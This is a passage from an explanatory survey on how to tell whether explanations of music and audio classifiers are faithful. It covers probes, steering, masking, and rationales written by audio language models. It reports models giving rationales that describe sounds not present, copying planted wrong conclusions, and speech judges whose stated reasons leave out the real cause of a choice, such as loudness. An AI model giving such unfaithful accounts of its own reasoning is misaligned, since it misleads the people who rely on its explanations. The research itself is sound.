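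For each channel, APEX finds the training recordings that produce the strongest response in that channel. It can then mark a small patch of the spectrogram, a moment, a frequency band, or a moment and a band together. Kawa and colleagues tested whether these regions mattered by masking them in recordings of birdsong. Without masking, the classifier's top choice was right 71 per cent of the time.

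| Accuracy after masking | Patch | Moment | Band | Moment and band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random region | 70% | 70% | 63% | 62% |
| Region from APEX | 63% | 62% | 37% | 32% |

The same test on a detector of synthetic speech was much less convincing. The average error rate was 1.8 per cent without a mask. Masking a patch or a moment raised it to 1.9 per cent, whether the region was chosen by APEX or at random. Masking a band raised it to 3.4 per cent when APEX chose the band and 3.1 per cent when it was chosen at random. Kawa and colleagues nevertheless take this as confirmation that APEX finds the critical regions.

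APEX was not tested on music, but other researchers have built musical prototypes. Alonso-Jiménez, Pepino and colleagues (2024) designed a music classifier around prototypes from the start in *Leveraging Pre-Trained Autoencoders for Interpretable Prototype Learning of Music Audio*. The prototypes in *A Model You Can Hear* (2022) are instrument sounds that a user can play back.

An example can make a sound easier to recognise, but the user still has to decide which property matters. If the prototypes for "Why I Sing the Blues" were five other B.B. King recordings, they would share both the chords and the guitar. APEX also requires a classifier that averages its activations over the whole recording just before the final layer. Each activation may cover a short stretch of sound, but averaging loses the order of those stretches, so a prototype probably couldn't represent a twelve-bar form.

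### Models that must pass through named qualities

Another approach is to build named musical concepts into the model. *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities* (Chowdhury, Praher and Widmer, 2021) does this for a network that predicts a song's emotion as two numbers, arousal (how energetic it is) and valence (how positive it is). The layer before the output has only seven numbers, trained to match people's ratings of 5,000 song snippets for melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic complexity, rhythmic stability, dissonance, tonal stability and "minorness".

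The network calculates each emotion as a weighted sum of the seven qualities, so each quality contributes its value multiplied by its weight. If a song had a rhythmic stability of 0.8 and the weight for valence were 0.5, that quality would add 0.4 to the valence. No one has to search for a direction afterwards. Restricting the network to these qualities reduced accuracy only slightly. On a collection of pop choruses, it explained 40 per cent of the variation in valence and 60 per cent in arousal, compared with 41 and 61 per cent for an earlier model.

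Chowdhury and colleagues then used the seven qualities to diagnose why a version trained on a dataset with little hip-hop overestimated the valence of hip-hop songs. On average, rhythmic stability contributed most to the high valence of those songs. They applied audioLIME, the method that switches instruments on and off, to the rhythmic stability value, which identified the vocals as the main contributor. They concluded that the network treated the regular rhythm of rapping as stability, and stability as positive emotion, whereas the emotion of a hip-hop song is mostly in the lyrics.

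From this diagnosis, the researchers predicted that retraining the network with more hip-hop would make rhythmic stability contribute less to valence, and it did. This result is better evidence for the diagnosis than plausibility alone, but the added dataset also differed from the first in other ways, so the retraining doesn't isolate rapping as the cause.

The design guarantees that every emotion prediction passes through seven numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that each number measures the quality it is named after. Training adjusted the numbers both to match people's ratings and to predict emotion, so the number labelled "rhythmic stability" may also carry other information that helps predict valence. A similar model for the twelve-bar blues would need qualities such as "IV in bar 5", and recordings labelled for each one. Anyone checking the model would then have to test whether the number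 for "IV in bar 5" changed with the chord in that bar.

### Cadences and expert analysis

A cadence is a chord movement that closes a phrase, often V to I. Because it relates notes at different times, it is closer to the blues form than a guitar tone is. *SMUG-Explain* (Karystinaios, Foscarin and Widmer, 2024) examines a network that finds cadences in written scores and compares its explanations with the work of music analysts.

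The network receives a score as a graph of notes, with links between notes that start together, overlap, follow each other or are separated by a rest. An explanation is a selection of these links, at most ten of each kind, drawn on the score. Because each link joins two notes, the explanation can show that one note mattered in relation to another, which a mask can't do.

Karystinaios and colleagues first tested faithfulness on six pieces. They checked whether the selected links were enough to reproduce a prediction and whether removing them changed it, then combined the two results into a score from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the best of four methods for selecting links, scored between 0.81 and 1.00. A simpler gradient method never scored above 0.06. The researchers then discussed three of the pieces in detail, drawing on published analyses.

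| Piece | Prediction | What matched | What didn't match or stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart, Sonata K280, second movement | Cadence in bar 8, correct | The descending melody and the I–V–I movement of the bass | The network labelled the early bass note as part of the cadence, but the annotators had not |
| Bach, Fugue No. 5 in D major | Cadence in bar 5, wrong | A bass that moves between V and I, as in the expert's analysis | The annotators marked no cadence there |
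| Chopin, Nocturne Op. 48 No. 1 | Cadence in bar 24, correct | Part of a long descending melody that the analyst had identified | The notes were out of order, and their effect on the prediction was ambiguous |

The Mozart and Chopin explanations also included the first chord of the piece. Karystinaios and colleagues suggest that the network used it to find the key, which would make sense because a chord is V or I only in relation to a key.

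The Bach example is less reassuring because the explanation resembled expert analysis even though the label was wrong. Karystinaios and colleagues suggest that the false cadence might support the analyst's reading of the bass. The resemblance might also arise because a selection of up to forty links will usually contain something an analyst has mentioned. They did not check how often a random selection would match, they judged the matches themselves, and they left tests with users for later.

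### Presence and use

Finding a concept inside a network does not show that the network used it to make the decision. In the example with two activations, *m* recorded the move to IV perfectly, but the blues score was 2*t*, so deleting *m* would not change any labels.

Researchers often look for concepts with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) trained probes on two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen, using synthetic clips of single chords. The probes could tell major, minor, diminished and augmented chords apart with at least 98.9 per cent accuracy.

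But probes trained on standard measurements of the sound, without either system, reached 99.2 per cent. The chord is already present in the recording, so a network that only passed the sound from layer to layer would also do well on this test. A probe's success therefore isn't evidence that a decision used the chord. TCAV goes further than a probe by measuring how the output responds, but only to tiny steps in a direction that may combine several properties.

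To show that a model uses a concept, a researcher has to remove or alter the concept and observe the output. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) does this with Aria, a network that continues a piece of music note by note. The researchers gave Aria Bach chorales that stopped on the V chord of a cadence and recorded which chord it produced next.

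Their probes could read two properties from Aria's activations. They identified the mode, major or minor, with up to 82.1 per cent accuracy, and the key with up to 65.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50 and 5.6 per cent. Silberschein and colleagues then added a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α**v**

Without this change, Aria resolved 81 per cent of the cadences to I. Pushing it towards the relative minor key (A minor for a piece in C major) made it choose vi, the home chord of that key, 32 per cent of the time. Pushing it towards the parallel minor (C minor) made it favour the minor version of I. Pushing the mode from major to minor also reduced the number of resolutions to I, from 110 to 58, but the other resolutions were spread across many chords. The mode was easy to read from the network, but changing it had a much less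 specific effect on the next chord than changing the key.

They chose the strength α that gave the strongest harmonic effect in each case, so these results show how a direction can change the output when someone manipulates it, but not how much it contributes otherwise. Editing the music itself comes closer to measuring that contribution. When Silberschein and colleagues lowered one note of the V chord by a semitone, making the chord minor, resolutions to I fell from 87.5 to 51.4 per cent in the major chorales. They then copied activations from the edited version into the original, one layer at a time. This had little effect in the first six layers, but the effect grew in later layers.

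Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, removed connections from two networks to test which ones the networks used to predict chords. The networks read music as text, with the chord names written out. Given a passage that starts on I and has just reached V, they have to name the root of the next chord, which is I. For each of 963 folk-tune passages, Yu and Xia traced the connections through which earlier symbols contributed most to that prediction, which were fewer than 6 per cent of all connections between symbols. Cutting them removed most of both networks' ability to name the right root, while cutting the same number at random made almost no difference.

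A random cut is a weak comparison, however, because most connections probably contribute very little. Cutting equally strong connections unrelated to chords would have been a harder test. Cutting connections also puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, much as silencing parts of a recording does. Yu and Xia also traced a new set of connections for every prediction, so they did not identify a fixed mechanism for harmony.

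Both studies show that a network can use harmony, which a probe alone cannot show. But those networks received notes or chord names and had to continue the music. A classifier that receives sound has to work out the chords first, and it may be easier to predict the label from the sound of the guitar.

### Why detecting I, IV and V is not enough

Suppose a checker finds that a blues classifier detects the chords I, IV and V, and that removing any of them changes the label. This shows that the classifier uses the chords, but it may not recognise the progression. The checker could test this by swapping the last two phrases of the basic progression, so that the chords run I, I, I, I, then V, IV, I, I, then IV, IV, I, I.

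| Property | Basic progression | Last two phrases swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Contains I, IV and V | yes | yes |
| Bars of I, IV and V | 8, 3, 1 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Changes from I to IV | 1 | 1 |
| Changes from IV to I | 2 | 2 |
| Changes from I to V | 1 | 1 |
| Changes from V to IV | 1 | 1 |
| IV in bar 5 | yes | no |
| V in bar 9 or 10 | yes | no |
| Twelve-bar blues | yes | no |

A classifier that only detected which chords occur would treat these two sequences alike, as would one that counted the bars of each chord or the changes between chords. All 1,980 arrangements of eight I's, three IV's and one V contain the same chords. Of the arrangements that start on I, 84 also have the same number of each kind of change as the basic progression, but only two of those 84 fit the short reference for the form. Those two differ from the other 82 in where the changes fall, so picking them out requires a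 detector that keeps track of the bars.

Assigning a Roman numeral to a chord requires a key. The probes for single chords only had to distinguish chord types, such as major and minor, not I from IV, so their accuracy doesn't show that a network encodes any chord's numeral.

Wei and colleagues also tested probes on progressions, which comes closer to what the blues requires. They used nineteen four-chord patterns, in twelve keys and with 92 instrument sounds. Six of the patterns consist of I, IV, V and vi in different orders. A probe that detected which chords were present but not their order could not distinguish those six, so its overall accuracy could be at most about 74 per cent. The probe on Jukebox reached 97.1 per cent, so Jukebox's activations carried information about the order.

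The standard measurements of the sound also beat that limit, scoring 86.8 per cent, probably because they include how the sound changes from one moment to the next. So this result, too, is evidence that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The clips also lasted only four seconds, a sixth of a chorus at 120 beats per minute. A network could track four chords in quick succession and still fail to track its position in the chorus long before bar 9.

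To build a concept vector for the blues form, a checker could draw the examples without the concept from the other 82 sequences and have the same band play both groups. The two groups would then have the same instruments, chords and number of each kind of change, so a direction that separated them would have to depend on where in the chorus the chords occur.

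## Explanations in words from audio language models

An audio language model answers questions about a recording in ordinary text, so it can describe the order of the chords, which a mask can't, and use concepts that a checker hasn't thought of, which a concept score can't. If someone asks it whether "Why I Sing the Blues" is a twelve-bar blues, it may write that the harmony stays on I for four bars and moves to IV in bar 5, so the song is a twelve-bar blues. A musician would accept that reason. But almost any introduction to the blues includes the same point about bar 5, so the model could have written this without using bar 5 of the recording.

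### How a model writes a rationale

An audio encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A language model receives these vectors together with the question and writes its output one word, or part of a word, at a time. Each new word depends on the sound, the question and everything the model has written so far. A rationale can therefore influence the answer only if it comes before the answer.

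Models learn from training what a good rationale looks like. *Music Flamingo* (2025) describes a model trained on 300,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning grounded in music theory. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers and for reasoning that resembles a reference. Both methods should make rationales more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

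Some training rationales start from the correct answer and work backwards to reasoning that leads to it. A model that learns from them is trained to justify an answer it already has. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge*, describe a team that rejected this common "reverse-engineering" and built its rationales by reasoning forwards from the question.

### Three origins of one sentence

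When a model writes "the IV chord enters in bar 5", the sentence may be a true report, written because of the chord in bar 5. It may be a guess, if the guitar tone suggested a blues and the model filled in what a blues usually does. Or the model may have added the sentence after reaching its answer, in which case the answer would have been the same without it.

These possibilities can overlap, since a model can add a guess to an answer it has already reached. It is easier to check separately whether the sentence depends on the sound and whether the answer depends on the sentence.

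| Sentence depends on bar 5? | Answer depends on the sentence? | What the sentence is |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a report that helped to produce the label |
| yes | no | a report that played no part in the label |
| no | yes | a guess that the model then relied on |
| no | no | a guess that played no part in the label |

Only the sentence in the first row is a faithful explanation, but all four look the same on the page.

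To test whether the sentence "The IV chord enters in bar 5" depends on that bar of the recording, a checker can reuse the broken form from the paired test, which swaps the first two phrases and so puts I in bar 5. A model that reports what it detects should stop writing that IV enters there. To test whether the answer depends on the sentence, the checker leaves the recording alone and changes the sentence to "the harmony is still on I in bar 5". The checker must then delete everything after it, because the last line of a rationale often reveals the answer, and have the model finish the rationale from that point.

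### Answering without the music

Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026), in *PianoBench*, measured how well models can guess the answers to questions about music. They wrote 250 multiple-choice questions about short piano passages from lesson videos, and favoured wrong options that a model without the music was likely to choose. Each model answered with no music, with the recording, and with a written list of the notes.

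| Model | No music | Recording | Notes as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0% | 64.0% | 88.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8% | 55.6% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with reasoning | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.4% |

Adding the recording gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a net gain of five correct answers out of 250 questions. It could work out most answers from the notes as text, so it did not lack music theory. None of the open-weight models gained more than 6 points from audio. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 16.8 points, so newer models can use a recording to some extent, but even its correct answers are weak evidence that it used the recording on any one question. The passages last at most 20 seconds, so a question about bar 9 of a chorus could be even harder.

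The problem also occurs outside music. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model can correctly answer a substantial portion of general audio questions without receiving the audio.

Models also write rationales about sounds that aren't there. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and the reasoning version of Audio Flamingo 3. They silenced part or all of each recording, and a separate language model rated how closely the new rationale matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On MMAU, a general audio benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 4.41 with a fifth of the sound silenced and 3.65 with all of it silenced. It often still described sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could hear nothing, and its score on questions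 about animal sounds fell from 4.68 to 2.35.

Part of the 3.65 may come from the question, which stayed the same, because any two rationales would echo it. Mousavi and colleagues don't give a score for unrelated rationales, so it is hard to know how much. The same test on the running example would be to send the model twenty-four seconds of silence and ask why it is a twelve-bar blues. If the model still wrote the sentence about bar 5, that would show it can do so without music, but wouldn't prove that it had done so for B.B. King's recording.

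*Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026) claims to be the first study of hallucinations about music specifically, and analyses them as failures of perception at five layers.

### Changing the rationale

Mousavi and colleagues also left the sound alone and edited the rationales, using four methods from earlier work on text models:

- They replaced some or all of the words with dummy Latin text. If the answer survives, the model may have needed only the extra computation that comes with writing more words.
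- They cut the rationale short from the end. If the answer survives, the model had probably settled on it earlier.
- They paraphrased it. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on something hidden in the wording.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer survives, the model did not follow its own stated reasoning.

Paraphrasing the rationale hardly changed either model's answers. The other three edits changed more answers when they removed or damaged more of the rationale. Both models' answers therefore depended on the meaning of their rationales, although the rationales often had little to do with the sound. Such rationales belong in the third row of the table above, as guesses that the models then relied on.

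These edits can't always show whether a model followed a reason or copied a conclusion. If a rationale ends "so this must be a parrot", cutting off the end removes both. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The researchers gave five models written reports about short pieces of music, like those an analysis program might produce. One task was to decide whether a piece moved to a major or a minor key. The pieces came in matched pairs with opposite answers, and a model had to get both right, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

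All five models scored 100 per cent when the report stated the conclusion. When it stated the wrong conclusion, all five gave that as their answer every time, even when they also had the recording. Three open models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Music Flamingo and Audio Flamingo 3) dropped to between 57 and 81 per cent when the report gave only the name of the new key, for example D major, although all three correctly identified D major as a major key when asked directly. With only the chord that leads to the new key, they scored between 0 and 26 per cent. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, scored 86 per cent with that chord and 82 per cent with only the chord's notes. Adding the recording to the notes lowered its score from 82 to 47 per cent.

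So even a rationale that correctly lists the chords of all twelve bars doesn't guarantee that the label followed from them. Some reports listed the chords bar by bar. On reports that gave measurements like these instead of a conclusion, the open models got about 35 per cent of the pairs right over two tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 90 per cent.

Rajesh and colleagues also tried making the answer depend on the rationale. Qwen2.5-Omni first wrote down what the report indicated, then had to answer from that statement without the report. In one task about musical structure, accuracy fell from 90 to 38 per cent because the statement often left out a number that the answer required. When it had the report, the model had been using evidence that it did not write down. A rationale about the blues that mentions only bar 5 could also leave out evidence that the model used.

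### The six measures of ARIA-Rubrics

Editing recordings and rationales takes time, so researchers have also tried to score rationales automatically. ARIA-Rubrics (Audio Reasoning Integrity Assessment) appeared in September 2026 in *Beyond Accuracy*. It needs no human-written reasoning for comparison. A prompt makes the model write four parts: Perception (the sounds it hears), Analysis (what they indicate), Reasoning and Answer. In the formulas below, P, A and R stand for the first three. The six measures are:

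1. *Acoustic grounding*, M1 = (1/*n*) × Σ sim(*e*ᵢ, *a*). Each *e* is one of the *n* sounds listed under Perception, and *a* is the whole recording. The similarity comes from CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with descriptions.
2. *Coherence*, M2 = ½ × [cos(A, P) + cos(R, A)]. This is how close in meaning each part is to the one before it.
3. *Coverage*, M3. A small language model rates how specific and informative P, A and R are, from 0 to 1. Any answer at all earns 1, and M3 is the average of the four.
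4. *Causality*, M4 = ½ × [1/(1 + e^*d*ᴀ) + 1/(1 + e^*d*ʀ)]. Here *d* is the change in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a small language model predicts the correct answer, after it receives the Analysis or the Reasoning.
5. *Progress*, M5 = ⅓ × [g(P, A) + g(A, R) + g(R, Answer)], where g is the estimated probability that the first text implies the second.
6. *Audio vocabulary*, M6. Each word of the rationale gets a score for its similarity to the closest of 417 audio terms, and M6 is the average.

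M4's scale is the least obvious. A rationale that does not change the prediction scores 0.5. If the Analysis lowers the perplexity of the correct answer from 5 to 3, *d* is −2 and that part scores 0.88. If the Reasoning then raises it from 3 to 4, *d* is 1 and that part scores 0.27, so M4 is about 0.58.

The final ARIA score is the average of all six measures. The paper applied it to nine models from 2024 and 2025 on two benchmarks, MMAR and MMAU-mini, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It also sorted the models into three modes. In *Reasoning*, the rationale leads to the correct answer. In *Scaffolding*, the rationale has all its parts, but they are too empty or irrational to support the answer. In *Decoration*, the rationale has no effect on the answer. These are the results on MMAR:

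| Model | ARIA | Accuracy | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.580 | 67.6% | Reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.569 | 62.6% | Reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.545 | 44.3% | Reasoning |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 0.509 | 27.3% | Scaffolding |
| Phi-4 | 0.490 | 27.1% | Scaffolding |
| Audio-Reasoner | 0.478 | 20.1% | Scaffolding |
| AudSemThinker | 0.464 | 31.1% | Scaffolding |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.444 | 17.7% | Decoration |
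| R1-AQA | 0.435 | 21.6% | Decoration |

On MMAU-mini, the ARIA scores ran from 0.451 to 0.582, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first.

One of the paper's examples shows how a false report can score well. Asked where a speaker came from, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the voice had no regional accent and chose the United States. The correct answer was India. The explanation scored 1 for progress, the maximum, because each part followed from the one before. The model was wrong that the speaker had no accent, but the paper credits it with genuine acoustic observation and blames a gap in its knowledge of Indian English.

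### Do the three modes hold up?

To check the modes, the researchers inserted altered rationales and asked each model for a final answer. They print the responses for one recording of a parrot. The three Reasoning models answered "parrot" after both a vague rationale and a nonsensical one about hooting. The two Decoration models answered "rooster" after the vague rationale and "owl" after the nonsensical one, which is strange because their rationales supposedly have no effect.

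A larger test in the same paper, on all of MMAR, casts more doubt on the claim. One inserted rationale was generic and ended with a wrong answer. Another described rain and thunder that weren't in the recording and gave no answer.

| Model | Accuracy with its own rationale | Wrong answer inserted | Wrong sounds inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.3% | 10.2% | 21.4% |
| AudSemThinker | 31.1% | 0.2% | 27.8% |
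| R1-AQA | 21.6% | 0.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.7% | 0.8% | 18.1% |

R1-AQA's accuracy fell almost to zero, when it would have stayed near 22 per cent if the model had ignored the inserted text. The model must therefore have followed the wrong answer nearly every time it could have been right. The wrong sounds caused no such drop. This fits what Rajesh and colleagues found with written reports, where models copied a conclusion much more readily than they drew one. The last column is weaker evidence because R1-AQA and Qwen2-Audio already had low accuracy, and about half the responses from Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio in that column contained no answer.

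*Beyond Accuracy* also interprets the same behaviour differently from Mousavi and colleagues. If a model keeps its answer after someone plants a mistake in its rationale, Mousavi and colleagues count that against its faithfulness. *Beyond Accuracy* counts it as a sign of real reasoning if the model goes back to the sound and gets the answer right. Someone who mainly wants correct labels will prefer a model that isn't misled by a faulty rationale. But that model's answer did not depend on the rationale it was given, so anyone who reads the rationale as an explanation learns less from it.

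### ARIA-Rubrics on the IV chord in bar 5

Suppose two rationales for "Why I Sing the Blues" list the same sounds (electric guitar, bass, drums, voice) and differ only in where they put the IV chord: one correctly puts it in bar 5, and the other puts it in bar 3. M1 uses only the list of sounds, so it gives both the same score. If a model listed "IV chord in bar 5" as a sound, M1 would compare the phrase with the whole recording, and that comparison can't show when the chord arrives. M1's score would also barely change if a checker swapped the first two phrases of the recording, since the same instruments would still be playing.

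The other five measures don't use the recording. M2, M3, M5 and M6 use only the model's text, and M4 also uses the correct answer. M4 might score the first rationale higher, because people who write about the twelve-bar blues usually put the IV chord in bar 5, and that could make the label easier to predict. But it would also score that rationale higher if the recording had the I chord in bar 5.

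M6's 417 terms include "guitar", "chord", "chorus" and "shuffle", so a rationale of just those four words would score close to 1 without making any claim about the music. The measure also skips words of fewer than three letters, including "IV". In "IV enters in bar 5", it would count at most "enters" and "bar", neither of which is on the list.

M1 resists crude cheating. Replacing every listed sound with the word "music" cut GPT-4o-audio's score from 0.395 to 0.175, but replacing a random half of the list with "music" or "speech" cut it only to 0.350. Averaging also rewards short lists. If the similarities were 0.5 for guitar, 0.4 for drums and 0.3 for bass, a model that listed only the guitar would score 0.5, while one that correctly listed all three would score 0.4.

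The paper compared its scores with human ratings from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully grounded and consistent). Nine annotators rated 90 rationales, ten from each model. (One passage gives 45 annotators and 450 rationales, but the other details fit the smaller numbers.) The correlation with human ratings was 0.671 for the full ARIA score, 0.563 for M1 and 0.070 for M6. The *p*-values for M1 to M5 match a sample of 18, which suggests that the researchers correlated averages for nine models on two benchmarks, not individual rationales. The ARIA score may therefore rank models fairly well but still be a poor guide to the quality of a single rationale.

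Like the listeners who rated L-MAC's highlighted sounds, the annotators could not know what had caused each answer, so agreement with them measures plausibility.

### Scoring against reasoning that people wrote

MMAR-Rubrics, which Ma and colleagues introduced in February 2026, scores a model's rationale against human reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns human-written reasoning for each MMAR question into five criteria, and GPT-4o decides whether the model's rationale meets each one. The score is the share of criteria met, or zero if the answer is wrong. This method would detect a rationale that put the IV chord in the wrong bar, provided the human reasoning mentioned the chord's location.

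In one example, the model had to judge the depth of a well from the sound of a falling stone. It chose the correct range, 200 to 300 metres, but used the formula for an echo instead of the one for a falling object, and a delay of about two seconds instead of eight. It met two of the five criteria and scored 0.4.

Scores on separate criteria agreed with the human choice in 17 of 50 pairs of rationales, disagreed in 2 and tied in 31. A single overall rating for each rationale agreed in 15 pairs and disagreed in 8. Using separate criteria seems to prevent some bad mistakes, but it often gives both rationales the same score.

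For "Why I Sing the Blues", the criteria might require I in the first four bars, IV in bar 5, V in bar 9, I in bar 11 and the conclusion that these make a twelve-bar blues. MMAR-Rubrics compares the rationale with this reference reason, so a model that relied on the guitar tone but gave the textbook progression as its reason would score 1. If it gave the guitar tone as its reason, it would score 0 or 0.2. A model that called a rock song a twelve-bar blues and accurately cited the guitar as its reason would score 0 because its answer was wrong.

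Ma and colleagues used it to rank entries in a public challenge that attracted 156 teams. The challenge had two tracks, one for single models and one for agents, which can use several models and tools. Because wrong answers score zero, the published score mixes accuracy with the quality of the rationales. Dividing that score by accuracy gives the average score for correct answers alone, which *Audio-Cogito* (2026) also recommends reporting.

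| Entry | Published score | Accuracy | Average for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 1st | 69.83 | 76.9% | 0.91 |
| Agent, 9th | 60.25 | 77.1% | 0.78 |
| Single model, 1st | 65.29 | 74.0% | 0.88 |
| Single model, 14th | 19.03 | 40.4% | 0.47 |

The first and ninth agents were almost equally accurate, so nearly all of the gap between them came from their rationales. In May 2026, *Audio-Mind* (2026) reported 66.5 for its own agent and 59.6 for Qwen3.5-Omni, a newer single model.

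The winning single model was trained with a reward for reasoning similar to a reference, so its high score partly reflects training for this kind of test. The second-placed team did no training and instead increased the weight that an existing model gave to the audio, a change at least meant to make the text depend on the sound.

The winning agent had more than 40 tools, including one for chord progressions. If its rationale cites that tool for the chord in bar 5, a checker can look up the tool's output and compare it with the recording. This makes the claim about the chord much easier to verify than a single model's report, but the checker still has to determine whether the label followed from that claim.

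### Speech judges and the reasons they leave out

Editing the sound can also reveal a cause that a rationale fails to mention. Huo, Mehta and colleagues published such a test in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (September 2026), using six models that judge speech quality. Developers use such models to compare speech generators and sometimes to train them. Two of the six were general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four, from 2025 and 2026, had specialised training: SpeechJudge-BTRM, SpeechJudge-GRM, UniSRM and SQ-LLM. All except SpeechJudge-BTRM compared pairs of clips and wrote rationales.

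The researchers tested three main kinds of change. They raised or lowered the volume of 80 synthetic sentences by 3 or 6 decibels. They paired 149 concise sentences with more detailed versions of the same meaning. For emotion, they used 800 recordings of ten people reading the same twenty sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Fifteen listeners also judged 60 of the pairs. In the table, a value above 0.5 means that the changed clip won more often than it lost, with ties counting as half a win.

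| Changed clip | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| More detailed wording | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Happy instead of neutral | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.403 | 0.217 |

The judges still didn't prefer the concise version when the researchers lengthened it by adding silence or repeating it, so clip length alone doesn't explain their preference for detailed wording.

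The rationales rarely named the change. For the volume test, the researchers counted words only in UniSRM's rationales. None contained "loud" or "volume", and 0.94 per cent contained technical terms such as "level" or "dB", while all of them contained words such as "prosody", "naturalness" and "quality". When a second of silence was added to each end of a clip, UniSRM chose the padded version at a rate of only 0.069, but at most 1.25 per cent of its rationales for that test mentioned the padding. For detailed wording, between 0 and 3 per cent of rationales mentioned length, depending on the judge. Rationales mentioned repeated speech more often, in 5.7 to 27.9 per cent of cases.

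Huo and colleagues caution that they counted words, and a judge that writes "prosody" might be referring to one of the changes. In the volume test, though, the two clips in each pair were the same recording at different volumes, so only loudness or the order in which the judge received them could explain its choice.

A rationale can also mention real differences and still give a bad reason. SpeechJudge-GRM compared two recordings of the same person reading a sentence, first in a neutral voice and then in a sad one. Its rationale correctly described the sad version as flatter and slower, with more pauses, but then called this human speech "highly artificial and robotic". The model gave the sad version 2 out of 10 and the neutral version 9.

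### Preferring a clip and accepting a reason

Listeners liked the louder clips slightly more than the judges did, so a developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with people would have found nothing wrong. Yet adding 6 decibels, which roughly doubles the height of a sound wave, doesn't make speech more natural. If the researchers had told the listeners that both clips were the same recording, few would have defended their choice by saying that one was louder.

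A preference shows what influenced people, including things they didn't notice. To find out what they would accept as a reason, someone has to tell them what differed between the clips and ask whether that difference justifies the choice. Huo and colleagues draw this distinction for loudness, calling it a shortcut even though listeners share it. But for sad speech, they treat listeners' agreement as a sign that the judges' penalty is mostly not a shortcut specific to the judges. A sad voice can still be natural, so listeners would also need to be asked whether sadness justifies the penalty.

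Suppose a researcher played people two versions of "Why I Sing the Blues", one with the guitar turned up, and asked which sounded more like a twelve-bar blues. Many might choose the version with the louder guitar, and an audio language model might too. The chords are the same in both versions, so neither is more of a twelve-bar blues. If the model said it chose that version because the IV chord enters in bar 5, its statement about the chord would be true, but it would not explain the choice, since the chord enters there in both versions.

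## Asking listeners to judge an explanation

Listeners can judge an explanation as well as a recording, but what their answers mean depends on the question. Suppose a classifier labels "Why I Sing the Blues" a twelve-bar blues, and a listener receives an explanation that names the chords. A researcher could ask the listener any of these:

- Do you find this explanation convincing?
- Does it match the reason you wrote down before you saw it?
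- If the recording changed in this way, would the model still give the same label?

### What each question measures

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation is convincing, or which of several explanations they like best. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compare popular explanation methods to find out which style users prefer. Listeners who rated L-MAC and Listen to Interpret answered similar questions, as did annotators who rated rationales for ARIA-Rubrics. Their ratings can help a developer choose a clear format. But confident wording, or a claim about the music that they can't check, may also convince listeners.

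Asking listeners for their own reason before showing them the model's makes the test of plausibility stricter. Someone who reads "IV enters in bar 5" will probably listen for that chord and may then believe they had noticed it all along. If they have already written "the singer sounds sad", they can't revise their reason to fit. A mismatch doesn't always count against the explanation, because musicians can give different good reasons and may even hear different chords. The researcher should also ask whether the listener would accept the explanation as a second good reason.

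Only the question about a changed recording gives evidence about what caused the label, because the listener's answer can be checked against the model's response. For example, of the invented classifiers in the paired test, A relied mostly on the form and B mostly on the instruments. A listener who thinks the label depended on the chords will predict that it disappears only when the form breaks, while one who thinks it depended on guitar tone will predict that it disappears only with new instruments. The table shows how often each listener would be right over the four altered versions of 100 recordings.

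| The listener thinks the label depended on | Correct predictions for A | Correct predictions for B |
|---|---|---|
| chords | 94% | 53% |
| guitar tone | 52% | 94% |

If an explanation of B named the chords, a listener who believed it would get barely half the predictions right, however convincing it sounded.

These scores need a comparison group that receives no explanation. Musicians in that group would probably assume that the model relies on chords, as they do, and would score 94 per cent on A, so a true explanation of A could hardly improve on that. The test is most informative when a model works in a way that people don't expect.

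Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. A prediction test partly meets their objection, since listeners don't decide whether the explanation is true, but the listeners' understanding still affects the score. A list of several hundred frequencies might be true of a model yet help nobody predict anything. If listeners predict better with an explanation than without one, they probably learned something true about the model from it. If they don't, the explanation may have been false, or they may have misunderstood it.

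### Listening instead of looking

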